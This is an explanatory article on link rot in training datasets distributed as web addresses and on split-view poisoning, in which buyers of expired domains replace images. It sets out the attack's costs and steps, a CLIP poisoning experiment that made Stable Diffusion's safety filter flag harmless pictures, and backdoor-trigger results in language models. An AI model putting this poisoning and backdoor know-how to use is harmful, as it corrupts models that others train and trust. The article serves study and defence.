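# Link rot in training datasets distributed as web addresses, and the poisoning risk it creates

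## How datasets made of web addresses work, and how their content changes

Many of the largest public datasets for training image models are lists of web addresses (URLs) and contain no images. Each entry holds a picture's URL, a caption from the page where the picture appeared, and a few measurements. Anyone training a model on such a URL-list dataset must first download the pictures from the websites that host them. The maintainer, the person or group that compiled the list, publishes it as an index that stays fixed after release, but the websites it points to keep changing.

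Link rot is the loss of content at a web address that once worked. Content drift is a change in what a working address returns. Because of both, two people who download the same dataset in different years train on different pictures and may fail to reproduce each other's results. An attacker can also register a lapsed domain name and send false pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) named this attack split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

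### What one record contains

Take an invented record. In the autumn of 2021 a small guesthouse shows a photograph of the local lighthouse on its website. The code of the page includes alt text, a short description for visitors who cannot see the picture. In the format of LAION-5B, a 2022 dataset from the non-profit association LAION, the entry for this photograph would look roughly like this:

| Field | Value |
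|---|---|
| Address | the file lighthouse.jpg on the guesthouse's domain |
| Caption | White lighthouse at the harbour entrance |
| Width and height | 1024 × 768 pixels |
| Language | English |
| Image-text similarity | 0.34 |
| Probability of a watermark | 0.02 |
| Probability of unsafe content | 0.001 |

Other maintainers publish fewer or more fields. *Conceptual Captions* (Sharma, Ding and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset with just two columns, caption and address, according to Google's documentation. *Dataset Card for COYO-700M* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 fields, including the number of faces and a score for visual appeal. Its sample record points to a picture of a dog in the upload folder of a dog blog, and many of the other hosts are similarly modest.

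The similarity figure comes from CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with text. One part of the model turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training pushes the vectors of a true pair towards the same direction and the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. The appendix to *LAION-5B* documents one training run in which each batch held 32,768 pairs, so every image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The captions serve as labels, so nobody has to label the images by hand. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how well an image and a text fit, and a higher value means a better fit. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on about 400 million pairs that it never released, which is why most replications rely on open collections such as LAION's, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep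 Representation Learning* (2026).

### From the crawl to the index

Most of these maintainers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, rather than crawling the web themselves. For *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) searched its metadata files for image tags with alt text and downloaded the pictures. They dropped captions shorter than five characters and images smaller than 5 kilobytes, and removed duplicates. Then they used CLIP to measure the similarity between each remaining image and its caption, and discarded pairs that scored below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. They stored the addresses and metadata of the remaining pairs in the index, but LAION "subsequently discarded all the photos", according to its *Questions, answered*.

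Google's pipeline for Conceptual Captions also rewrote the text, for example shortening "Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles" to "Crowd at a concert" (*Creating Conceptual Captions*). *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a larger successor, left captions mostly raw but replaced people's names with a placeholder to protect their privacy. In both cases, the captions are fixed once the maintainer publishes the index.

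*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that the curators of LAION and DataComp keep only image-text pairs whose image they managed to download. Every address in such an index therefore worked at least once, when the maintainer's software visited it. Many addresses fail at this stage. To build CommonPool, the candidate pool of the DataComp benchmark, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues tried about 40 billion downloads from crawls going back to 2014 and obtained about 16.8 billion pairs (*DataComp*, 2023).

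| Dataset | Maintainer | Released | Image-text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions 3M | Google | 2018 | 3.3 million |
| Conceptual Captions 12M | Google | 2021 | 12.4 million |
| LAION-400M | LAION | 2021 | 413 million |
| LAION-5B | LAION | 2022 | 5.85 billion |
| COYO-700M | Kakao Brain | 2022 | 747 million |
| CommonPool | DataComp team | 2023 | 12.8 billion |

A dataset's addresses are older than its release year suggests. Kakao Brain, a South Korean AI company, released COYO-700M on 30 August 2022 but drew its addresses from crawls made between October 2020 and August 2021, so even the newest were about a year old at release. A new edition can also consist of old addresses. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs.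 It contains only links from the original, all about two years older by then.

### Why maintainers publish addresses and not files

The most obvious reason to distribute web addresses instead of images is storage. One full download of LAION-5B took up 240 terabytes, according to the documentation of Romain Beaumont's *img2dataset* (2021), a widely used download tool. *LAION-5B* gives the size of the addresses and captions as about 800 gigabytes, which is one three-hundredth of the full download.

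Copyright is another reason to distribute addresses instead of images. LAION claims ownership of the metadata, which it licenses freely, but not of the images. It describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet", and Kakao Brain likewise leaves each picture under whatever licence its owner chose. The maintainer can still face copyright claims, because somebody has to copy an image to run CLIP on it. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION over one of his pictures, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Robert Kneschke v LAION*, 2025). The court accepted that LAION, as a non-commercial research body, could rely on the German exception for scientific text and data mining. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* lists the case as pending at the Federal Court of Justice.

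Distributing addresses instead of images also helps protect privacy. A person who finds a picture of themselves through LAION-5B can ask the host to delete it, and the picture then drops out of every later download without any action by LAION. Removing the entry from the index is less effective, because LAION cannot change old releases that circulate by torrent. Gadre and colleagues also cite safety as their reason for withholding the raw images. Some link rot is therefore an intended result of the format. A permanent public archive of the pictures would solve the reproducibility problem, but people could no longer remove their pictures from later downloads by having the host delete them.

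LAION-5B's maintainers wrote in its datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's contents and limits, that they could not guarantee that the samples would continue to exist and that the dataset was too large to archive. Gadre and colleagues gave the same answer for CommonPool and added that the content at a link might change.

### What happens between collection and download

To download the pictures, a user gives the index to a tool such as *img2dataset*. The tool splits the list into batches, requests each address, resizes the pictures (to 256 by 256 pixels by default) and packs them with their captions into files ready for training. One machine can process 100 million addresses in 20 hours, and ten machines fetched LAION-5B in a week. To keep up that speed, the tool by default waits only ten seconds for an image and does not retry the address, though it retries once any batch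 that failed as a whole. It records whether each download succeeded and, if not, the error.

Carlini and colleagues write the index as a set of N pairs (url, c), where c is the caption or label. The maintainer collected a given pair at time t, when the address returned the picture x. The user downloads from the same address at a later time t′, perhaps months or years afterwards, and receives x′, whatever the address returns then. The maintainer inspected and filtered (x, c), but the user trains on (x′, c), and nothing in the bare pair (url, c) ties x′ to x. The index fixes the addresses but not the data they return, though people treat both as fixed, a confusion programmers may recognise from working with pointers.

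In the simplest case, x′ does not exist. Suppose the guesthouse redesigns its website in 2023 and removes the old photograph. When a student runs the download in 2026, the server returns a "not found" error, the tool logs a failure, and the student's copy has no lighthouse picture from this source. The picture can also be missing from the copy because the server was slow, even though it is still online. In both cases, the student can see the failure in the log.

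Harmless drift leaves no such trace. The guesthouse may keep its photograph but move to a hosting service that compresses images more heavily, so the student receives the same lighthouse in a file whose bytes all differ from the original's. Or the owner may put a newer photograph at the old address, taken in winter from the other side of the harbour, and the caption still fits well enough. The tool records a success in both cases, and for most purposes it should. The change becomes a problem when the new picture no longer matches the text. For example, the address may now return a grey box with the words "image unavailable", which the model receives labelled as a lighthouse even though nobody meant any harm.

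In the third case, the guesthouse closes, its owner stops paying for the domain name, and a stranger registers it. The student's request for lighthouse.jpg now goes to the stranger's server, which can return anything, and the tool again records a success.

### How a lapsed domain reaches a stranger

That last outcome is possible because domain names are registered only for a fixed term. A registrant pays a company called a registrar and has to renew before the term ends. If the registrant doesn't renew, the name goes through a waiting period under rules from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. The registrar may delete the name at once or first allow a grace period of up to 45 days, according to ICANN's *Part V*, a guide to renewal. After deletion, the old registrant has 30 days to reclaim the name, which ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires for nearly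 all generic endings such as .com. After five more days, the name goes to whoever asks first, according to ICANN's *Domain Name Renewal Expiration FAQs* (2018). An unrenewed domain therefore becomes available between 35 and 80 days after it expires.

An expired domain is one whose registration has lapsed, so its addresses no longer lead anywhere. It becomes a buyable domain when a registrar offers it for sale to anyone. Until somebody buys it, the pictures are gone and the index has only ordinary link rot. Once somebody does, the addresses work again.

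The new registrant can replace the old picture without access to the old website, its files or its passwords. A web address contains a domain name, which the user's computer looks up in a public directory to find out which server to contact. Whoever holds the registration controls that directory entry. The new holder points the name at their own machine, places a file of their choice at the path in the index, and then receives every request for the old picture. Encryption does not prevent this, because the certificate that secures a connection is proof of control of the name, which the new holder has. Carlini and colleagues obtained valid certificates for every expired domain they bought in their study.

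Attackers were buying lapsed domains before image datasets existed. They have used them to impersonate defunct banks, take over email accounts that belonged to the domain, and supply malicious code to websites that still loaded a script from the old address. Many other buyers only want to show advertisements to stray visitors. A URL-list dataset also gives attackers a public list of images that people will keep requesting, with the caption each image will have in training.

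### Data poisoning and what the attacker can do

Data poisoning means placing false examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker may want the model to misclassify one particular picture, or may plant a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a chosen answer whenever it appears. Large models tolerate many random errors in their training labels, but far fewer coordinated ones. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one false example in 100,000 was enough for some attacks. The earlier researchers assumed that the attacker could alter the training set. It remained unexplained how an outsider would get false examples into a collection of hundreds of millions of pictures without guessing in advance which parts of the web it would cover.

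The paper's threat model, its list of what the attacker can and cannot do, assumes an attacker with little money and no special skill. They can read the index, as anyone can, and change the images on domains they own, but they cannot edit captions or add or remove addresses. They know nothing private about the maintainer or the download tool, and everyone else involved behaves honestly. The attack also depends heavily on the assumption that the user does not compare the downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original. The user cannot make this check with only the pair (url, c).

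An attacker cannot change the captions in the index, but can choose which ones to exploit by choosing which domains to buy. One approach is to buy the domains that supply the most pictures for the money. An attacker with a specific aim would instead search the index for suitable captions and check which of the matching domains are for sale. For example, to make a model call oil rigs lighthouses, the attacker could register the closed guesthouse's domain and put a photograph of an oil rig at the old path. The index would then pair that photograph with the original lighthouse caption. A single pair would hardly matter among 5.85 billion, so the attacker would repeat this with other lighthouse captions on other lapsed domains.

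The attacker does not need to know when anyone will download the dataset and only has to keep paying for the domain. The attack cannot change copies that a laboratory downloaded and kept while the original site was still running. Carlini and colleagues leave out stronger methods, such as breaking into a live website or tampering with unencrypted traffic, which would let an attacker change the content at more of the dataset's addresses.

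In frontrunning poisoning, the other attack in the same paper, the attacker edits a page such as a Wikipedia article just before a scheduled snapshot copies it, so they need control of the page for only a few minutes. Moderators may soon undo the edit, but the false text stays in the snapshot, and every user receives the same poisoned copy. In split-view poisoning, by contrast, the user downloads something the maintainer never saw.

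## What repeat downloads show about lost and changed content

Researchers who recently downloaded URL-list datasets retrieved between about a third and three quarters of the entries. The share depended on the age of the addresses, the material behind them and the download tool's rules. The studies also define failure differently, so their percentages do not measure a single rate of decay.

### How many images still download

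An early study, *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets* (Lakic, Rossetto and Bernstein, 2023), covered 24 datasets with more than 270 million addresses in total and found that over 20% of the content was no longer available. Individual addresses had no release dates, and none of the correlations tested reached statistical significance, so the study gives little idea of how quickly addresses disappear.

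*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for the DataComp collection, released in 2023. The researchers were downloading its images to write new captions for them. By 3 April 2026 their crawl had processed 371.8 million of 940.9 million addresses and fetched a file from 282.9 million, or 76.1% of those processed. Another 24.0 million requests ended in a 403 error (the server refused access) and 23.6 million in a 404 error (the server found no such file). For 10.9 million addresses, the domain name no longer led to any server. The paper lists no cause for the remaining failures, about 30 million or 8% of the addresses processed. The crawl was still running, so these results cover only the part of the list it had reached, which was not a random sample.

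In the same crawl, only 147.0 million of the processed addresses, just under 40%, gave a usable image, mainly because Oh and colleagues rejected 129.8 million images whose shorter side was under 256 pixels. A small image may be exactly the file that the maintainer saw, so its rejection is not evidence of link rot. Treating the 40% as a survival rate would put the loss at 60%, two and a half times the share of downloads that failed.

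### Web pages and PDFs

Text datasets can take the same form. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) extracted 122 million texts from 26 crawls of German academic websites, dating from October 2012 to June 2025. Because European law is less settled on redistributing such a collection than on analysing it, they released only an index, citing LAION-5B as a precedent. Because they kept the archived texts, they could check how much of the original a user would get back.

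They ran the test on 3 August 2026. For HTML pages and PDFs separately, they drew 5,000 random records from the tenth of the index with the highest automatic quality scores and 5,000 from the rest. Their tool tried each record's main address, then any alternatives, and counted a download as successful if one of them returned a public file within the tool's access and size limits. It then extracted the text again and compared it with the archived version. The table gives the results for the whole index, with the two quality groups weighted by their share of it.

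| Stage reached | HTML pages | PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| File downloaded | 36% | 40% |
| Text extracted | 29% | 40% |
| Text at least 0.8 similar to the archived text | 9% | 25% |
| Text identical to the archived text | 5% | 8% |

The similarity score divides the number of five-word sequences that two versions share by the number that occur in either. Identical texts score 1, and a page with a new date in its footer still scores close to 1, whereas a single changed character fails the exact-text test. Even by the similarity score, only about a quarter of the HTML pages that still downloaded had kept most of their text. A university department's news page, for example, can stay at the same address for ten years while its text changes completely. Counting working addresses would therefore miss most of the change in these HTML pages.

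PDFs change less, and they score low on the exact-text test for a different reason, which is that the same file can yield slightly different text each time it is processed. The tool turns each page into a picture and uses a neural network to extract the text, and the network's output can vary with the graphics hardware and with how the software groups pages. In 23% of all PDF records, the downloaded file matched the archived one byte for byte. Only 36% of these identical files reproduced the archived text, so the test missed almost two thirds of the PDFs that had survived intact. Across all PDF records, 8% reproduced the archived text. Since 36% of 23% is about 8%, nearly all of these matches came from unchanged files.

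Unlike Lakic and colleagues, Idahl and colleagues knew when each text had been online. Downloads succeeded for 19% of HTML pages from the February 2013 crawl and 75% from the June 2025 crawl. For PDFs, the figures were 18% and 83%. Age clearly matters, but a quarter of the HTML pages from the newest crawl failed after only 14 months. The figures are a rough guide to the effect of age, because the researchers tested all records on one day and had different numbers of records for different years.

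### Why a download fails

A failed download does not always mean the content is gone. Web servers answer each request with a three-digit status code, and Lakic and colleagues list 86 different codes outside the range that signals success. Code 410 means the owner has permanently removed the file. But 401 means the visitor must log in, 429 means too many requests in a short time, 451 means the content is withheld for legal reasons, and 503 usually means the server is temporarily overloaded. Some of the listed codes have no generally accepted meaning.

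The two 2026 studies are detailed enough to separate some of these causes. The figures below are shares of all the addresses or records each team tried.

| Outcome | DataComp images | RefinedGAW HTML | RefinedGAW PDFs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded | 76% | 36% | 40% |
| File missing | 6% | 25% | 22% |
| Domain name not found | 3% | 13% | 14% |
| Server refused access (403) | 6% | not itemised | not itemised |
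| Excluded by the site's robots.txt | not itemised | 21% | 19% |
| Other failures | 8% | 6% | 4% |

Missing files and missing domains are the best evidence that content has disappeared. They account for about 9% of the DataComp addresses, and failures of all kinds account for 24%, so the share of images that are gone from their addresses probably lies between those figures. The corresponding range for RefinedGAW's HTML pages is 38% to 64%. Differences between images and pages may not explain most of this gap, because the DataComp team had checked its addresses much more recently than the crawler had visited most of the academic sites. Some of the missing domains have expired and can be bought by new owners.

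A website's owner uses a robots.txt file to set out what automated visitors may fetch. Idahl and colleagues built their tool to obey the current version of that file, even for texts the original crawler was free to collect. If every page excluded in this way still exists, 57% of the HTML records remain online rather than 36%. Hong, Hutson and colleagues point out in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of the personal information in CommonPool, that many owners have tightened their rules since 2023 to keep AI developers out. They also report that CommonPool's download software ignores robots.txt, which its developers consider impractical to check, although it respects "do not crawl" tags on individual images. Two people who start from the same index on the same day can therefore end up with different datasets if only one of their tools obeys robots.txt.

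Other barriers are harder to recognise. *Theia* (Giano, Severini and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt part of a dataset of disaster photographs, and ran into both dead links and servers that block automated visitors. It also had to guard against error pages saved under an image's file name. A login wall can have the same effect if the server sends its login page in place of the picture and reports a success. The tool can reject a web page because it does not decode as an image, but it counts a placeholder picture as a success, so failure counts can also understate the loss.

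The downloader causes some failures. Oh and colleagues used *img2dataset*, whose short default time limit may explain part of the 8% without a listed cause. Repeated attempts would help distinguish deleted files from servers that were only temporarily overloaded. Giano and colleagues set their tool to retry each failed address at increasing intervals before it stopped trying.

### Pictures that changed behind working addresses

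Carlini and colleagues report the largest count of changed images. They compared LAION-400M at its release in November 2021 with copies they downloaded in April and August 2022. The original files no longer existed, so they computed CLIP vectors from the downloaded images and compared them with the vectors LAION had computed from the originals. They counted an image as modified if the cosine similarity between the two vectors was below 0.99. By that measure, 175 million images had changed by April and 183 million by August, more than two fifths of the index. In August, 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one modified image.

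A similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about eight degrees between the vectors, so the threshold is strict. It will detect that a lighthouse photograph has been replaced by an advertisement, because the vectors of two unrelated pictures are much further apart. It can also flag the same photograph after its owner has cropped it, added a watermark or compressed it more heavily. Nobody can tell from the score which of these changes occurred, or check without the original files.

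The threshold can also miss real changes, because CLIP summarises the general content of a picture and a small altered detail may barely change its vector. An attacker could also design a false image whose vector is close to the original's. The 183 million is therefore not a count of replaced pictures, and images outside it may also have changed.

The count of modified images reached 175 million after the first five months but rose by only 8 million in the next four, when a steady rate of change would have added about 140 million. Much of the first figure may therefore reflect a difference between LAION's original processing and the later downloads, such as how the software resized the images before computing the vectors. The 8 million, about 2% of the index, may be a better guide to how many pictures changed in those four months, although it is a net figure. Carlini and colleagues also examined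 a few thousand of the domains, including the 700 with the most modified images, and found nothing malicious. Many of the domains still belonged to their original owners or were up for sale.

### What the losses do to reproducibility

Teams that download the same index in different years train on different data, and even simultaneous downloads can differ because of temporary failures. If each of two teams lost a random 5% of the entries to slow servers, almost 10% of the index would be in one copy but not the other. If a paper names only the dataset, readers cannot tell from it which version of the data the model was trained on.

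The RefinedGAW records that still download are a biased sample of the original, which makes the loss more damaging than random loss would be. Among HTML pages, 45% of the records in the top quality group still downloaded, against 35% of the others. This was partly because the top group contained more recent pages, but after Idahl and colleagues adjusted for age, a gap of 6 percentage points remained (8 for PDFs). Their quality score is an untested automatic ranking, so it is unclear what kind of page survives better. A later download does over-represent recent material and durable websites. If a model trained on such a download scores lower than the published one, the cause could be the training method, the smaller number of examples or the changed mix.

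Replacing the lost entries restores the number of examples but not the original selection. Giano and colleagues wanted exactly 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, a collection of more than a million images in 43 disaster categories that its maintainers publish as labelled addresses. Whenever a download failed permanently, their tool took another address from the 1.7 million remaining links. This is a sensible way to get a training set of a fixed size, but the result depends on which websites were online and responded to the tool's requests at the time. The same procedure a year later would select a different 100,000. If photographs of some disasters disappear faster than those of others, perhaps because news sites delete old galleries, the replacements will not correct the imbalance.

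A team can avoid new losses by training on a copy that somebody stored earlier. Citing link rot, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) used copies of Google's two Conceptual Captions datasets from 2021 in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*. The copies contained 2.9 million of the 3.3 million pairs in the smaller dataset and 10.9 million of the 12.4 million in the larger one, so each was about 12% short. Google released the larger dataset only in 2021, so most of its shortfall must have arisen within months, through addresses that were already dead, failed downloads or later clean-up of the copy.

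The missing pairs do little harm to the study's own comparison. Char and colleagues trained 60 models to find out how the sizes of CLIP's image and text components affect its performance, and all the models for a given dataset used the same stored copy. Comparisons with scores from papers that used fuller data are less reliable. Char and colleagues warn that the missing samples "may lead to minor differences in performance". Minor differences can matter in this field. The smallest decline they tested for statistical significance was 0.8 percentage points in the average score.

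The same problem arises when researchers compare a new method with an old published result. Suppose a team wants to know whether its method beats a CLIP model from 2021. Without the original training files, the team can either quote the old score, which came from different data, or retrain the old method on the files that are still available. Retraining gives a fair comparison on today's data, but it does not show whether the original result was correct.

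Char and colleagues did not measure how far the missing pairs shifted their scores. A controlled test would use an intact stored copy to train three models: one on every entry, one on only the entries whose addresses still work, and one on the same number of entries chosen at random from the full copy. Comparing the first and third models would show the effect of having less data, and comparing the second and third would show whether it matters which entries disappeared.

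## Expired domains and poisoned training: surveys, server logs and experiments

Carlini and colleagues provide the main evidence on how easily someone could poison a dataset by buying expired domains. They surveyed the domains in ten datasets in 2022, logged requests to domains they had bought, looked for signs of earlier attacks and trained a model on poisoned data.

### How much of each dataset was for sale

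The researchers looked up every domain name in each dataset from two data centres in different places, in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups showed that the name did not exist. They counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar listed it for sale in August 2022. They left out names held by squatters, who register domains to resell them, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive.

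To see how many images $1,000 would buy, they then ranked the buyable domains by dataset images per dollar, using Google Domains prices from July 2023. LAION-2B-en in the table below is the English-language part of LAION-5B. Each image count is the percentage multiplied by the dataset's size.

| Dataset | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions 3M (2018) | 1.04% (34,000) | at least 0.08% (2,600) |
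| Conceptual Captions 12M (2021) | 1.19% (148,000) | at least 0.12% (15,000) |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 0.71% (2.9 million) | at least 0.05% (204,000) |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 0.29% (6.7 million) | at least 0.01% (232,000) |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 1.51% (11.3 million) | at least 0.10% (747,000) |

The researchers requested prices for only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset, so the last column is best read as a minimum. The buyable share across all ten datasets ranged from 0.01% to 0.61% in the latest version of their table, but the paper's text gives 0.02% to 0.79%.

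Carlini and colleagues report that exposure increases with a dataset's age. The three oldest collections, which are lists of face photographs from 2010 to 2015, fit this pattern, with 3.7% to 6.5% of their images on expired domains. The captioned datasets fit it less well. COYO-700M had five times the share of LAION-2B-en, which came out in the same year, and a larger share than Conceptual Captions 3M, which is four years older. The kind of website a dataset links to probably matters as well as the dataset's age.

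A few domains supply a large share of the exposed images, so an attacker who buys those first gets the most images per dollar. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. That is roughly 680 images per dollar, compared with an average of about 200 for the full $1,000. The same $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of COYO-700M, or about 75,000 images.

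A dataset can be vulnerable to poisoning on the day it is released. Kakao Brain released COYO-700M on 30 August 2022, while the study was under way, and the researchers checked it that day. They found that 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000. By then, its oldest addresses had had almost two years to lapse. Three more datasets, released in 2023 after the first version of the paper, had 0.09% to 0.24% of their data on expired domains.

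These shares will have changed since then, because more domains have lapsed and other people have probably bought some of those that were on sale. In the 2026 DataComp crawl, 3% of addresses had no working domain, but that figure doesn't show how many of those domains were available to register.

### Who was still downloading

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset to measure how many people still made new downloads of the datasets and could therefore receive false images. They chose the three domains that supplied the most images and three at random from the others on sale. Carlini reported in a 2023 talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, that the purchases gave them control of about 0.01% of each dataset.

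For twelve months from August 2022, the researchers' server answered each image request with a "not found" error, so download tools skipped the entry as they would have skipped a dead domain. On each domain's home page, the researchers explained the study and offered to return the name to any owner who had lost it by accident, but nobody got in touch.

The server received about 15 million requests a month, including many from general web crawlers and ordinary visitors. The researchers picked out the dataset downloads by applying two rules to each IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Under the recall rule, the address had to request at least 90% of the dataset images the researchers controlled, including at least one from each of the six domains. Under the precision rule, at least half of its requests to those domains had to be for images in the dataset. A person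 who follows an old link fails the recall rule, and a crawler that collects everything on a site is likely to fail the precision rule.

For Conceptual Captions 3M, 2,401 IP addresses requested images. The precision rule alone left 2,007, the recall rule alone left 70, and both together left 64. Carlini and colleagues' table lists at least 29 downloads of this dataset a month, but they do not explain how the 64 addresses relate to that figure. The corresponding figures are 10 for LAION-400M, 7 for LAION-2B-en and 5 for COYO-700M. They write that newer datasets attract more downloads, yet the oldest of these four has the highest count.

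In total, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They say this total covers six months, although they describe twelve months of logging. The order of the requests is good evidence that these were real downloads. An index lists its entries in random order, and most users of Conceptual Captions 12M requested them in exactly that order, some within hours and others over several weeks. In addition, 77% of all traffic carried the browser identification built into *img2dataset*.

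The true number of downloads is probably higher than 800. The rules miss downloads that a team splits across machines with separate IP addresses, and downloads that a user pauses and resumes from a different connection. They also miss partial downloads. For example, users of LAION-Aesthetics, a smaller collection drawn almost entirely from LAION-2B-en, request far fewer than 90% of the monitored pictures. However, some teams may have downloaded the same dataset twice, and nobody knows how many downloads led to a trained model.

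### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already used this method. They looked for domains that had been bought since the dataset's release and whose images had also changed. They took the date of each domain's last purchase from public registration records.

For Conceptual Captions 3M, the researchers had the original files and could compare the pictures directly. Among the domains with more than ten images, one looked suspicious. It belonged to a squatter whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison of the files' exact bytes turned up two more domains, but their owners had not changed. Their domain records had lapsed temporarily, and the images had been re-encoded. For LAION-400M, the researchers had only the CLIP vectors of the original images, and they found no domain with both signs.

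The squatter probably had no interest in training data, but anyone who then downloaded the dataset to train a model would have got the same advertisement paired with the caption of every picture that used to be on the domain. An attacker would do much the same with a picture of their choice.

The search covered two of the ten datasets, and for LAION-400M it stopped at copies from August 2022. In Conceptual Captions 3M, it would have missed an attacker who used many domains with ten or fewer images each. It would also have missed someone who broke into a website without buying the domain, or who restored the original images before the researchers looked. The result is reasonable evidence that nobody had carried out a large, crude attack on these two datasets by then, but weak evidence against small attacks.

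In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) later scanned the 2.3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions 3M that they could still download. They trained a CLIP model on the pairs, ranked the images by how isolated their vectors were, and inspected the top-ranked images by eye. They report no deliberate attack, but they did find placeholder pictures reading "this image is no longer available", each still paired with its original caption.

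The researchers also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. This repetition had accidentally created a backdoor. They reconstructed a visual pattern from the trained model, and adding it to unrelated photographs produced the backdoor's answer in 92% of cases. The same procedure worked in 99% of cases on a public model that others had trained on Conceptual Captions 12M.

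SecurityBrief UK reports that the security company Infoblox believes one criminal group has spent more than $7 million on over 10,000 expired domains to use for malware, illegal streaming and gambling. Such a buyer could gain control of dataset images without knowing it.

The best-documented recent case of a group trying to influence training data is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the network almost certainly exists partly to shape the answers of language models. Common Crawl held 37 of its English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The operators published the material on their own websites, without using expired domains, and made it easy for crawlers to find. Everyone who uses a given crawl receives the same text, so this is not split-view poisoning.

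### A CLIP model trained on replaced images

Earlier researchers had poisoned CLIP models trained on about 3 million images, assuming that the attacker could write the captions. Carlini and colleagues tested whether poisoning would still work in a dataset more than 100 times larger, with captions the attacker could not change. They replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M rather than using the domains they had bought, so no other user was affected.

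For the first test they chose ten labels from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes. For a label such as "apple", they selected 1,000 entries whose captions contained the word and whose domains were for sale, keeping the total price for all ten labels below $1,000. They replaced all 1,000 images with one unrelated picture, so training pulled that picture's vector towards the vectors of 1,000 different captions about apples. The attack succeeded if the finished model, choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet labels, picked "apple" for that picture.

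The second test targeted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The filter compares an image's CLIP vector with the vectors of a list of unsafe concepts and flags the image if it is too similar to any of them. For each of ten harmless pictures, the researchers replaced 1,000 images that LAION's metadata marks as unsafe. The attack succeeded if the filter flagged the harmless picture.

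Because training on LAION-400M is expensive, the researchers tested all 20 attacks in a single model, using 20,000 false images in total. The attack on object labels worked for six of ten targets, and the attack on the filter worked for nine of ten. The filter may be easier to attack because the picture only has to come close enough to some unsafe concept, whereas an object label has to score higher than 999 others.

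The 1,000 images for each target are about 0.00025% of the 408 million images that Carlini and colleagues count in LAION-400M. The paper's appendix gives 0.000025%, which is too small by a factor of ten.

With only ten targets per test, the success rates are imprecise. For six successes in ten attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval is 26% to 88%. The researchers also did not test fewer than 1,000 images, so a smaller number might be enough. Each attack was meant to change the model's answer for one particular picture. They did not test broader attacks, such as making a model mislabel every photograph of an oil rig as a lighthouse.

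In the survey, about 2.9 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images were on expired domains, and an attacker could have bought the domains behind about 204,000 of them for $1,000. The experiment used 1,000 images per target, so 204,000 would be enough for about 200 targets if every caption were suitable.

The attacker needs entries whose captions already name the target, and most do not. To find 1,000 of them among 204,000, the word must appear in about one caption in 200. If "lighthouse" appears in one caption in 10,000, the attacker would get only about 20. To find more, they would have to choose domains by caption instead of price, which raises the cost, and a rare word might not have 1,000 captions on buyable domains. Carlini and colleagues chose their ten labels because enough matching captions were available, so their 60% success rate applies to words common in captions on buyable domains.

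### How many poisoned examples a model needs

Recent experiments suggest that the success of a poisoning attack depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the dataset. A larger dataset may therefore be no safer, even though the same purchased domains would make up a smaller part of it.

Huang and colleagues ran almost the same attack on their copy of Conceptual Captions 3M. They paired one random picture with existing captions that contained the word "banana", at a rate of 0.01%, or about 230 pairs. The attack succeeded in both types of CLIP model they trained. Its poisoning rate was 40 times that of each attack in the LAION-400M experiment, but it used only about a quarter as many pairs. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and neither looked for the smallest attack that would work.

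*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports a similar result. At a fixed poisoning rate, attacks on CLIP began to succeed once the dataset was large enough to include sufficient false examples, and success then levelled off. For attacks on a single picture, this happened at 35 examples per target. The attacker in these experiments altered the captions, which the buyer of an expired domain cannot do, so 35 is probably too low for a URL-list dataset.

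The largest experiments are on language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

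The figure of 250 does not apply to CLIP, which learns from image-caption pairs, not running text. It is more relevant to text datasets published as web addresses, where a domain's new owner could write the whole document, including the trigger, without needing to find matching captions.

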